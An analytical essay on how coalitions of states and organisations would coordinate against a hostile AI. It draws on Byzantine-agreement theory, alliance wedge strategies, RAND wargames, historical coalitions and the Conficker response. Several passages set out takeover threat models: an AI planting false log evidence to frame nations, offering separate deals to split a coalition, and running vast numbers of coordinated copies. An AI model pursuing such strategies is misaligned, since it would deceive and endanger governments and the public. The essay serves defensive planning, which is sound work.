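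Suppose a lead agency tells a French and a Japanese agency whether to disconnect their networks, and the attacker controls one of the three. The honest agencies should all do the same thing, and if the lead agency is honest, they should do what it ordered. The French agency is told to disconnect, but the Japanese agency reports an order to stay connected. The French agency can't tell whether the Japanese agency is lying or the lead agency sent two different orders. It has to disconnect, because the lead agency may be honest. If the Japanese agency is honest and was told to stay connected, it has to obey for the same reason. A compromised lead agency can therefore split its partners by sending them different orders. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the compromised agency can keep repeating the same lies.

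The problem can be solved by adding a fourth agency, say a Canadian one. The three partners tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one partner lies, the other two still see two true versions and one false one. If the lead agency lies, all three partners compare the same versions and reach the same decision.

In general, a coalition needs at least 3f+1 members to tolerate f traitors, so ten members can tolerate three traitors, but nine can tolerate only two. The proof builds on the case of three members, who cannot withstand even one traitor. If nine members could withstand three traitors, then three members could withstand one by each playing the parts of three of the nine. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as generals agreeing to attack within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many members.

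The method also requires many messages. With ten members and three traitors, one member's report may have to pass through four rounds of messages, and the last round alone can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 of them. The process repeats for each of the ten members' reports. Officials could not read and forward that many messages, though programs could. The coalition has to send them even if it has no traitors, because it can't be sure that it has none.

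Digital signatures make the task easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, partners can detect a lead agency that sends two different orders by comparing them, so three agencies can cope with one traitor. Honest members can then agree on what each member reported, however many traitors there are. To decide sensibly by majority vote, they still have to outnumber the traitors. Tolerating f traitors therefore takes 2f+1 members, so a coalition of ten can tolerate four. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, had already given this figure for signed messages. Signatures don't reduce the number of rounds needed in the worst case.

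A signature proves who sent a report, but not that the report is true. Suppose an AI plants false traces in a power company's logs, and the company honestly reports that a foreign government attacked it. Every member can verify the company's signature, and they all then accept the same false report. Lamport and colleagues note that their method ensures only that everyone works from the same information. For important information, they recommend several separate sources, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

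Shared software is a weakness here too. The theorem's result depends on the number of traitors, regardless of how hard each one was to create, and a single intrusion into a program that six of ten agencies use could compromise all six.

These results describe what a group can *guarantee* against the worst possible liars, using messages alone. Government agencies can also send someone to inspect a partner's machines, or expel a member they suspect. But this takes time, and expelling an honest member helps the attacker split the coalition.

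### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

Members can also distrust each other for political reasons. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes allies' fears of *abandonment*, where an ally fails to honour its commitment, and *entrapment*, where an ally drags its partners into a fight over interests they don't share. A firm promise of support reduces an ally's fear of abandonment but may make that ally more reckless. A vague promise keeps the ally cautious, but it gives the ally reason to look for other allies and is less likely to deter the enemy.

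Snyder's main historical example is the decade before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany. He could do little to reassure the Germans, because France and Russia might have abandoned Britain if he had tried.

Both fears could arise among states defending against an AI. A country that disconnects its networks might fear that its partners will keep theirs running and take its customers. It might also fear that a hasty ally will bomb a data centre in a third country and draw everyone into a war. An attacker could encourage the first fear by leaking a real or forged message in which an ally discusses a separate deal, and the second by provoking the coalition's most aggressive member. Snyder wrote about rivalry between states, so applying his ideas to an AI is an inference.

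### Wedge strategies in the 1930s and since

A *wedge strategy* is an attempt to split an opposing coalition by treating its members differently. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that such strategies are most likely to have large effects when the divider offers concessions to only some of its opponents. Often the favoured state only has to stay out of the conflict, not change sides.

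In August 1939, Germany kept a coalition from forming against it. Britain and France had spent the summer negotiating with the Soviet Union about an alliance against Germany. Hitler offered Stalin a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided Poland and much of eastern Europe between them. Britain could not match that offer because it had guaranteed Poland's independence. Germany invaded Poland nine days after the signing, without having to fight the Soviet Union. The pact lasted 22 months, until Germany attacked the Soviet Union.

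Britain had less success with Italy. In 1938 it agreed to recognise the Italian conquest of Ethiopia, partly because it hoped to loosen Mussolini's ties with Hitler. But Mussolini wanted more territory around the Mediterranean, much of it controlled by Britain or France, and Germany could encourage this while giving up little itself. Italy signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939. It stayed out of the war for the first nine months, then joined on Germany's side.

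Defenders can also use wedges. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* concludes that British policy was a necessary cause of Spain's decision to stay out of the Second World War, although Franco had won the Spanish Civil War partly with German help.

*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) lists questions that Crawford recommends to any state considering a wedge. The state should ask how much harder its main enemy would be to deal with if the target joined that enemy, and whether neutralising the target would be enough. It should also ask whether it can outbid the enemy on whatever the target wants most, whether it can deliver the reward soon and without others' help, and whether its own allies agree. Germany could answer all of these favourably in 1939, while Britain could not outbid Germany for Italy.

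Crawford also pointed out that NATO's unanimity rule is a weakness, because a rival that wins over one member, even a very weak one, can block a decision by the whole alliance. When a response needs unanimous approval, a member that has made a separate deal can prevent it, rather than just delay it as a slow member would.

Even so, recent wedges have failed more often than they have succeeded. At the seminar that Lee summarises, Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, who wrote a 2022 study of the same title, presented six attempts by China or Russia to loosen a country's ties with the United States between 2013 and 2021. They found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Both powers often turned to pressure when rewards failed, and this sometimes backfired, as when Chinese pressure pushed Australia closer to the United States. Six cases are too few to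 establish a general success rate. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa also disputes the view that coercion merely drives opponents together, and argues that history contains enough exceptions to need explaining.

### What an AI could offer

An AI could negotiate with every member of a coalition at the same time and make each a different offer. Chatbots already hold millions of separate conversations a day, so this is technically possible. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, finds that the alliances of whoever is trying to split a coalition can get in the way, but an AI acting alone would have no allies to consult.

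An AI might split a coalition by bargaining with its member governments separately, but this is conjecture, and no AI is known to have tried it. The AI would need to offer something the governments want, such as a new technology or a promise not to attack their hospitals, and be able to deliver it. The governments would also have to keep the offers they receive secret from each other, or at least fail to agree on a common response.

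The most doubtful step is trust, because a government may see no reason to believe a hostile AI, though a little trust may be enough. Suppose each of ten states would lose 100 units if the AI won and 5 by fighting. If all ten fight, they win with probability 0.8, and every state that drops out lowers this by 0.1. A state that fights alongside the other nine can expect to lose 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25. If it drops out, the AI wins with probability 0.3, so the state can expect to lose 0.3 × 100 = 30 and is better off fighting.

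Now the AI promises to spare any state that drops out. A state that thinks the AI will keep its word with probability p has an expected loss of 30(1 − p) if it drops out, which is less than the 25 it expects to lose by staying if p is above one sixth. Even a state that is 80 per cent sure the AI is lying would therefore accept. Each departure makes the next more tempting. Once four states have left, a fifth will leave if it thinks there is even a one in thirteen chance that the AI will keep its word. If all ten accept because they see a 20 per cent chance that the AI is honest, the AI is certain to win and each state can expect to lose 80, more than three times as much as if they had all fought.

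The coalition can make such offers less attractive by penalizing deserters. If it took 10 units from each deserter whenever it won, the first state to leave would need to believe that p was above 0.4. The numbers are invented, and the model ignores loyalty, shame and the possibility that voters would remove a government that made such a deal. Still, Stalin accepted Hitler's offer after years of open hostility between their governments.

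### The Robot Insurgency exercises

An attacker might split a coalition without offering its members anything, if they blame one another for the attack. The closest evidence comes from RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's most senior national security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor.

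In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the government has established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. Their motives are unknown and they don't communicate.

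The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also made players favour more aggressive measures.

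The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They decided to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous machines. In every run, the players doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, most of which belong to private companies. They also worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis.

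In the second turn, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital and that a back channel set up in advance would help. They also wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The government might therefore be unable to trust the lines it would use to organise a joint response, which would leave it facing the generals' problem with the attacker controlling the messages.

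The exercises are limited evidence about coalitions. They represented one government, and nobody played China or an American ally. RAND designed them to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would want, not to measure coordination, so they provide no decision times. About two thirds of the 50 places went to analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials. The designers also decided how far the AI had spread.

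The AI in the scenario didn't try to frame anyone, but a real one might. The players' answers suggest that if false evidence persuaded Washington for a week that China was responsible, and Beijing that the United States was, the two governments most able to contain the AI would spend that week preparing to fight each other. This didn't happen in the exercises. Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the scenario with players who could identify the attacker quickly, which would help to show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing who the attacker is.

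### Would a common enemy unite its opponents?

An AI known to be hostile to everyone might unite its opponents rather than divide them. Balancing theory offers some support for this. Kenneth Waltz argued that states tend to join the weaker side against the stronger, because the stronger side could threaten them next if it won. Stephen Walt added that states respond to threats more than to power alone, and that aggressive intentions are one sign of a threat. An AI openly at war with humanity would be threatening by either standard.

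Snyder similarly argues that when no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others, forming alliances can leave everyone less safe. An alliance against a clearly expansionist state doesn't have this drawback. In the example of the ten states, clear hostility would push p towards zero, and no state would accept the AI's offer. The RAND players' wish to work with China once they knew they faced a rogue AI also fits the theory, though no Chinese officials took part, so the exercise couldn't show whether China would agree.

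The theory is weaker on timing. An AI that wanted to avoid uniting its opponents could hide its hostility, or direct it at one country while helping the others. Crawford uses wedge strategies to explain why balancing sometimes fails even when it should work well. States that receive a good enough offer leave the fighting to others, join the stronger side or try to avoid notice.

States would also remain rivals while they fought the AI. Snyder finds that states have more reason to fear being abandoned by their allies, or dragged into their allies' conflicts, when several great powers can change sides than when there are two fixed blocs. If no state could safely side with the AI, the coalition and the AI would be more like two fixed blocs. But the United States and China would each still have to consider what the other would do with its forces after the AI's defeat, and whichever state contributed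 most to the common defence might end up weaker.

Overy's *Multilateral Relations and Security Crises in the 1930s* describes cooperation between states as limited and unstable, with no fixed alliance system until the eve of war. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States united against Germany only after it had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. By then Poland and France had already fallen, but the remaining allies had the territory and the years they needed to recover. Snyder thought that since about 1870 wars had moved too fast for states to form a successful defensive alliance after the fighting began, and an AI could leave them even less time.

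## How coalitions have fared against single opponents

The Allies of the Second World War lost Poland and France before they had fully combined, and still won. Political scientists who have counted coalition victories have found that coalitions win more often than one would expect from the theory of coordination. Their counts cover only wars between human armies, and states had some choice about which of those wars to fight.

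### Coalitions in battle

In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) studied 492 major battles from 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They counted a side as a coalition if forces from at least two political communities, such as two states or a state and a rebel army, fought the battle together. Of the 984 sides, 228 were coalitions. Coalitions won almost 54 per cent of their battles, compared with 45 per cent for forces that fought alone.

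Coalitions must have done at least as well against single opponents as they did overall. When two coalitions fight each other, at most one can win, so coalitions win at most half the time in those battles, which lowers their overall win rate. So in battle, coalitions have not usually lost to a single opponent.

Whether partners had fought together before mattered more than whether a force had partners at all. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60 per cent of the time. Those without such experience won only 40 per cent of the time, less often than forces fighting alone. This held whether the coalition outnumbered the enemy or was outnumbered. However, earlier battles together did not improve the chances of coalitions that included American forces or consisted entirely of democracies, both of which won much more often than they lost.

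Practice may not account for the whole gap. A coalition that loses its first battle badly may never fight a second, so the experienced group probably contains more of the coalitions that were strong from the start. The benefit of having partners may also depend on a member's type of government. Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast (*Better Together Or Alone*, 2018) argue that fighting alongside others helps non-democracies but does much less for democracies.

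### Does a single commander help?

*Successful Military Coalitions* (Morey 2018), an early version of *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020), looked at whole wars instead of battles. The data cover 188 warring sides since 1816, with the largest wars split into separate theatres. States count as a coalition only if they made a joint military plan. Morey sorted the coalitions by how much control the members gave up and estimated each type's chance of winning, holding constant who attacked first, the balance of power, and the number of states and democracies on each side.

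| Command arrangement | Coalitions in the data | Estimated chance of winning the war |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | none | 21% |
| Independent commands: a shared plan, which each army carries out separately | 3 | 33% |
| Joint command: a committee of commanders | 10 | 49% |
| Unified command: one commander directs all forces | 17 | 63% |

The trend is steep, but none of the differences between neighbouring rows is statistically significant, and only three coalitions had independent commands. The best-supported result is that coalitions under a unified command did better than sides without a coalition.

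One of those three was the group of Arab states that fought Israel in 1948. According to Morey, they planned to attack from several directions at once so that Israel could not reinforce every sector. The plan broke down before the fighting began, and each army attacked separately, which let Israel deal with them one at a time. This is probably the clearest case in the data of a coalition that lost because it was divided.

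Morey classified each coalition by the most integrated command it ever had, which may exaggerate the benefit of unity. The Allies on the Western Front in the First World War count as unified, although they had a common commander for less than eight of the war's 51 months. Many governments accept a foreign commander only when they are desperate, and a coalition that loses quickly is defeated before it appoints one. Some coalitions may therefore have unified their command only because they had already survived long enough to do so.

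Morey also found that, for a given amount of power and a given command structure, more states meant a lower chance of winning. In the model, each additional non-democracy reduces a side's odds of victory by about 37 per cent, but each additional democracy raises them by about 38 per cent. If a lone non-democracy gains two non-democratic partners and the balance of power stays the same, its odds fall by about a fifth if all three keep independent commands, but triple if they accept a single commander. Coordination overhead would look roughly like this in the record of wars, since the same total power wins less often when more governments control it.

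In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) found that in wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000, states with larger coalitions beside them were more likely to win major contests. Earlier studies had found that democracies tend to win their wars, and Graham and colleagues attribute most of that success to the size of the coalitions democracies fight in. Their result is compatible with Morey's, because Morey's estimate assumes that total power doesn't change, whereas partners bring soldiers, weapons and money. A new member adds to D, the defenders' combined strength, but lowers c, the share of it that they can use, so the coalition gains only if the first effect is larger.

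A unified command is not the best choice for every coalition. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) argue in *Organizing for performance* that the command structure has to suit the resources each partner brings. Mahoney (2023) adds in *How Friends Fight* that a unified command may make an army more effective in battle without creating the political conditions the coalition needs to succeed.

### Wars that states chose to fight

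All these comparisons have a selection problem. States decide whether to join a coalition, and they may prefer the side that is going to win anyway.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a side wins 70 per cent of 100 easy wars and 30 per cent of 100 hard ones, with or without partners. If partners join 50 of the easy wars and 30 of the hard ones, coalitions win 44 of their 80 wars (55 per cent), and lone sides win 56 of their 120 (47 per cent). A mild preference for easy wars would thus produce almost the same gap that Cappella Zielinski and Grauer found in battles, even if coalitions had no military value.

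The bias can also make coalitions look weaker than they are, because states look for partners when they expect a hard fight. A state that faces a strong coalition may also back down, so the wars that the coalition would have won most easily never take place. Partners often demand limits on an operation in return for their help, which weakens the coalition's threat. The political scientist Scott Wolford finds that partners can make war more or less likely, depending partly on how strong the target is (Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (2014)).

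Morey's control for the balance of power removes only part of this bias, because governments know things about their chances that no dataset records. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) goes further by modeling the crisis and the war together, using data on which disputes escalated as well as who won them. It concludes that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners free-ride and compete with each other. This supports the idea that c differs from 1 for armies, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how governments bargain.

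### A rule for fighting Napoleon

The opponents of Napoleonic France had a long time to learn to work together, a process that statistics on whole wars can't show. France defeated five coalitions between 1792 and 1809, but most of the states involved survived because France took land, money or an alliance from them and left their governments in place. Austria lost four wars in this period and was still able to fight a fifth.

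Russia and Prussia formed the Sixth Coalition in February 1813, after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia. Napoleon beat them twice in May. In early June both sides agreed to an armistice, which gave the coalition about ten weeks to bring in Austria and prepare a plan.

The allies signed the plan at Trachenberg, in Silesia, on 12 July. It called for three armies to attack Napoleon's marshals and threaten his communications while avoiding battle with Napoleon himself (History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*). If he marched against one army, it would retreat while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines. Austrian and allied staff officers had drafted their plans separately but reached similar conclusions, according to the military history proceedings *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, which describe the plans as cautious and designed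 for the realities of coalition warfare.

The rule needed few messages. Napoleon's forces stood between the three armies, so a courier might have to ride for days to get around them. If a commander had needed to ask the other two for instructions, their answers would have arrived too late to be useful. Under the plan, each commander mainly needed to know whether Napoleon was in front of him, and his own scouts could often tell him. The armies also didn't have to attack at the same moment, so they avoided the problem of the two generals who can't agree on a time. A retreat by one army and an advance by another helped even if they happened days apart.

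The coalition also made it harder for a member to leave. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the armies were multinational partly so that Napoleon couldn't defeat the allies one by one and partly to limit acts of national self-interest. The Army of Silesia, for example, contained Russians and Prussians. A government that wanted a separate peace would have had to withdraw its troops from an army it shared with its partners.

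The plan worked against Napoleon's subordinates. Between 23 August and 6 September, the allies beat four French forces that he was not commanding in person. Napoleon spent much of the campaign hurrying east to support Marshal Macdonald against the Army of Silesia, but he did not get the battle he wanted (Rickard (2017), in *War of Liberation 1813*). The allied armies eventually converged on Leipzig and defeated him there in October.

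The largest allied army broke the rule at Dresden. By 25 August, most of it had arrived outside the city, which a much smaller French force was defending. According to *Battle of Dresden*, the coalition then procrastinated. Three monarchs were at the army's headquarters, and each could object to the commander's orders. Napoleon arrived the next morning. The allied leaders discussed whether to withdraw, but their attack began before they had called it off, and they lost heavily over two days. The rule worked well between distant armies, but it failed at this headquarters because the allies could talk face to face and reopened the question of whether to follow it.

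Napoleon's mistakes also helped the allies. *Napoleon's Gamble in North Germany 1813* criticises him for repeatedly sending large forces to capture Berlin under ineffective commanders, which left him weaker at Leipzig. The allies also had far more soldiers by then. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a simple rule can let a coalition use its superior numbers, but weaker evidence that the rule would have saved an outnumbered coalition.

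The Sixth Coalition adopted the rule four and a half months after it formed, and 21 years after the first war between France and its opponents began.

### Five days in March 1918

Britain and France went to war with Germany in August 1914 without agreeing who would command their armies. Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, thought he had authority over all the troops in the theatre. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, had told the British commander, Sir John French, that he was never to come under an Allied general's orders. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer describe how the two armies argued over where the British should stand in the counter-offensive on the Marne. The dispute delayed the attack and gave the Germans more time to prepare. Sir John French accepted Joffre's direction during the battle but insisted on his independence again afterwards.

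In October 1914 the British and French armies divided command around Ypres, with Sir John French leading the British troops and General Ferdinand Foch the French. Their units were so intermixed that neither commander could issue an order without the other's approval. The armies held the line under this arrangement, but it depended on both men being willing to consult each other all day.

In February 1917 the British government tried a bolder experiment, placing its army under the French general Robert Nivelle for one offensive. Nivelle had promised a breakthrough, and his failure to achieve it gave opponents of a common command a strong argument.

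Germany attacked on 21 March 1918, hoping to win before the United States could send most of its army. The offensive struck mainly at the British, near the point where their line met the French. The British commander wanted to protect the Channel ports and the French commander wanted to protect Paris, so each army had a reason to abandon the other. If both had retreated towards the places they wanted to protect, a gap would have opened between them.

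On 26 March, five days after the attack began, the two governments assigned Foch to coordinate their armies on the Western Front. On 3 April they also gave him strategic direction of operations. National commanders still controlled tactics and could appeal to their own governments, so command was not fully unified. Foch could move reserves to where the front as a whole needed them, and in the summer he organised the series of offensives that ended with the armistice in November.

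The decision came five days after the German offensive began and nearly 44 months into the war. The allies had known about the problem since the Marne but accepted a remedy only when both armies were in danger. They survived until then because the war moved slowly. German infantry advanced about 65 kilometres on foot, outran their artillery and supplies, and faced defenders who could bring up reserves by train. American troops were also arriving in large numbers, and Morey accepts that their part in the victory can't be discounted.

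France and Britain remembered this lesson in 1940, and the British army in France served under French command from the beginning, again with a right of appeal to London. Germany attacked on 10 May, broke through within days at a place the French had thought hard to cross, and by 17 June the French government was asking for an armistice. Historians tend to blame the French deployment and slow reactions more than quarrels between the allies. A common command did not make up for the wrong plan, and the allies lost France before they could correct it.

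### The Conficker worm

Coalitions of companies and volunteers have also fought single opponents, and the best-documented case involved malware. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the coalition. The members commented on the draft, so the report is partly their assessment of their own work.

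The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. At one monitoring station, the number of infected computers trying to break in each hour rose from about 3,000 to 115,000 overnight. The worm gave its unknown author or authors potential control over millions of machines.

The author had to send the infected computers instructions to make use of them. Every day each computer calculated a list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them, and the author could register any of these and leave new code there. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could predict the list and register the domains first. But they had to block all 250 every day, while the author needed only one. A security company had tried this defence against another network of infected computers in 2008, and ran short of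 money after about two weeks.

The coalition against the Conficker worm formed about ten weeks after the outbreak. It began with an email list on 28 January 2009, and its core members met at a conference in Atlanta a week later. The core members included Microsoft, researchers from Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation, and the three companies that ran the .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz domains. Antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure also joined. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, agreed to waive its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The worm also used Chinese domains, and China's registry quickly agreed to help once a public holiday was over. According to some analysts, the registry blocked even domains that already had owners. When the coalition announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every Conficker domain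 for the next ten days.

Four days after the announcement, the author released a new version that could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. In late February, researchers identified another version, which was due to start generating 50,000 domains a day on 1 April. These were spread over 116 top-level domains, 110 of which belonged to countries or territories. Adding domains probably took the author little work, but the defenders had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of registries in more than 100 countries.

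ICANN had never tried to reach all these registries in an emergency. It used whatever contacts it had and sent each registry a briefing that explained the threat and what to do. The vast majority cooperated. Some registries said they first had to check their national laws or needed a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. A few said their laws didn't allow them to register the domains as requested.

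The coalition made very few mistakes, but they did damage. In March it failed to block two or three domains, which let more machines receive the new version. Nearly a million machines switched to it in all. At 250 domains a day, the group had handled about 11,000 since the start of February, so its error rate was roughly one in 4,000. At the same rate, it would have missed about a dozen domains a day once there were 50,000 to block. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, so each missed domain would have reached about one machine in a hundred. The group automated much of the work, and on 1 April it blocked every domain.

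A week later, the author got around the blockade. Machines with the new version could pass code directly to each other, and the author used these connections to install software that sent spam and tried to frighten users into buying a fake antivirus program. That software removed itself in May, and the author had released nothing further by the time of the report.

The members considered it their greatest success that the author never regained control of the older versions, which had infected most of the machines. They did worst at cleaning those machines, and between five and thirteen million computers still had the older versions a year after the outbreak. Nobody had identified the author by then, despite Microsoft's offer of a $250,000 reward. It is unclear how much the blockade prevented, since the author may have lost interest, been frightened by the publicity, or never planned anything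 worse. Several members thought that a determined author would have found a gap in it.

No one in the group could give orders, and one member said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". This seems to conflict with Morey's finding about unified command, but blocking domains was easy to divide. Each registry could work through its own list without talking to the others, even when 100 more were added. Cleaning computers was also easy to divide, but it needed action from millions of owners, many of whom didn't know they had a problem or couldn't install the patch on pirated copies of Windows.

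Trust replaced some of the missing authority. Most of the early members already knew each other, and one estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names would appear in other such efforts. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also lists trust as a critical element. But trust was hard to extend. By late March the email list had at least 300 people on it, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which made decisions easier but left some leaders without an overview.

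Governments as institutions contributed little beyond American funding for some of the research the group relied on. The US government's computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March. Members complained that officials took their information and gave nothing back.

The volunteers also got tired. Some registries later stopped blocking domains for the newer version of Conficker because of the cost or legal doubts. When asked whether the community could have handled two such worms at once, one member thought it would have found a way, and another thought it had no chance. A third said this had already happened, and that the criminal program Zeus had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

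### How much of this applies to an AI opponent

Each of the successful coalitions survived long enough to fix its problems. A coalition's chance of doing so depends on how dangerous its opponent is. Suppose an opponent has a 2 per cent chance each month of winning outright against a badly organised coalition. A coalition that needs 44 months to reorganise survives that long with probability 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the probability falls below one in 10,000, and even a coalition that needs four and a half months has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. These rates are invented, but they show why the record of past coalitions may be too encouraging. Napoleon needed weeks to march an army across Germany, and he made peace with governments he had beaten. An AI attacker might be much faster and might not let the losers recover.

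The win rates of past coalitions aren't a good estimate of the defenders' chances either. Human leaders often misjudged the wars they started, and sometimes started them because waiting looked worse. A patient AI could avoid open conflict until it expected to win, so the conflicts that occurred would be those in which the coalition was weakest. But an AI that expected people to find it and shut it down might have to attack early, as Germany did in March 1918, leaving the coalition with a weaker opponent.

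The rule from 1813 relied on Napoleon being in only one place at a time and on his marshals being worse commanders than he was. If an AI can run many copies of itself, the copies may all be equally capable, and a coalition that retreats from the best commander would then have to retreat everywhere. The idea could still be useful if the copies share a scarce resource, such as computing power. Defenders could then agree beforehand to avoid the contests in which the AI is strongest and attack whatever it can't duplicate.

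Conficker is closer to the kind of attack an AI might make, but its code contained the date the new domains would come into use, 1 April, and the method for calculating all of them. The defenders therefore knew weeks ahead what they had to block, and the worm's author could not change the list without sending out new code. AI agents can choose their next step as they go, so defenders who copied such an agent's program might learn how it works without being able to predict where it would appear on a given day.

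The coalition also benefited from a bottleneck, because all the domains belonged to a system with a known set of registries, and one organisation had at least some means of contacting each of them. If a hostile AI depended on rented computers, the companies that own large data centres might be able to play a similar role. If it ran on millions of stolen machines, there would be no equivalent list of owners, and the Conficker clean-up suggests that removing software from those machines would be hard.

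No coalition has practised against an opponent of this kind. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer doubt that exercises can replace the experience of fighting together, and the inexperienced coalitions they studied won two battles in five. The members of the Conficker group had at least worked together on smaller threats for years. Defenders today can gain some of the same experience from attacks by criminals who use AI, as long as the companies and agencies that handle those attacks are the ones that would have to work together in a larger crisis.

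## Whether an AI attacker would really act as one

How much division hurts a coalition depends partly on whether its opponent is divided too. In the example of ten states with about 33 usable units of skill, a hostile AI with 40 units is ahead only if it can use more than 83 per cent of them. The reasons to expect an AI to manage this are theoretical, while the evidence against it comes mostly from tests of AI agents that were doing ordinary work and did not have to hide from anyone.

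### Copies with the same goal

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and forgo some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get everyone inside the larger company to serve its interests. Two AIs would face the same choice, and Dai thought they might find merging much more attractive.

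Dai developed the idea in two posts in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of what each is trying to achieve. AIs that could do this would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post also says that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

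A hostile AI that copies itself does not need to merge with anything, so the second post, Dai's (2019) *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, is more relevant here. Dai imagines a company whose workers are all AIs that share the chief executive's aims. Human companies stop growing at some point because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Dai attributes most of these costs to differences in values, which lead people to shirk, conceal information and spend money on checking each other. Copies with the same values could ask one another for the truth and believe the answer.

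Copies of an AI that shared one goal would avoid much of the overhead that weakens a coalition. In the example of 25 members who share the benefits of security, they would buy 49 units, as a single owner would, instead of 9. They also would not be tempted to make a separate peace if they cared only about the common goal. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, writing that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

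Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. On this view, AIs could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, because they could outnumber their opponents and acquire more resources.

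Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against humanity, without trying to show it, and asks what would follow. His conclusion therefore depends on Dai's argument or a similar one. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the scenario also leaves out competition between states for chips, materials and territory. If that competition produced several rival AIs, the coalition might not face a single population of copies.

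### What shared goals leave in place

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Dai's argument in the comments on the second post. In his experience, large companies had difficulty more because their plans were too large and complicated to understand than because employees had the wrong aims. Explaining the whole plan to every copy of an AI might also take a lot of resources. Different parts of the AI would have different knowledge and skills.

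Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could let each division run itself and step in only when there was something to gain from coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest cause significantly larger coordination costs than other factors do. Dai then had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what the other causes were but got no answer.

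Some of the other causes are familiar from organisational economics and computer science. The table shows which costs would remain even if every copy started out identical.

| Cost | Do shared goals remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tasks and burdens | Yes | No copy gains from getting a better deal than another |
| Monitoring and free-riding | Yes, while the goals stay the same | No copy benefits from leaving work to others |
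| Exaggerated or concealed reports | Yes, while the goals stay the same | An honest report serves the sender's own goal |
| Delay and limited bandwidth | No | Messages take time to send and to process |
| Divided knowledge | No | Each copy has seen only part of the situation |
| Conflicting or duplicated work | No | Two copies may change the same thing unawares |
| Uncertainty about whether a message arrived | No | The two generals' problem does not depend on motives |

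Several of the remaining coordination costs can be small for copies of an AI because they are software. Radner's limit on processing delay implies that combining reports from 300 million copies takes at least 30 steps, which programs might complete in less than a minute. Copies can also pass on an order word for word, so the loss Williamson describes at each level of a hierarchy would come only from misinterpretation. With ten subordinates per superior, 300 million copies need nine levels. If each level preserves 99 per cent of the intention, 91 per cent of it reaches the bottom, compared with 39 per cent if each level preserves 90 per cent.

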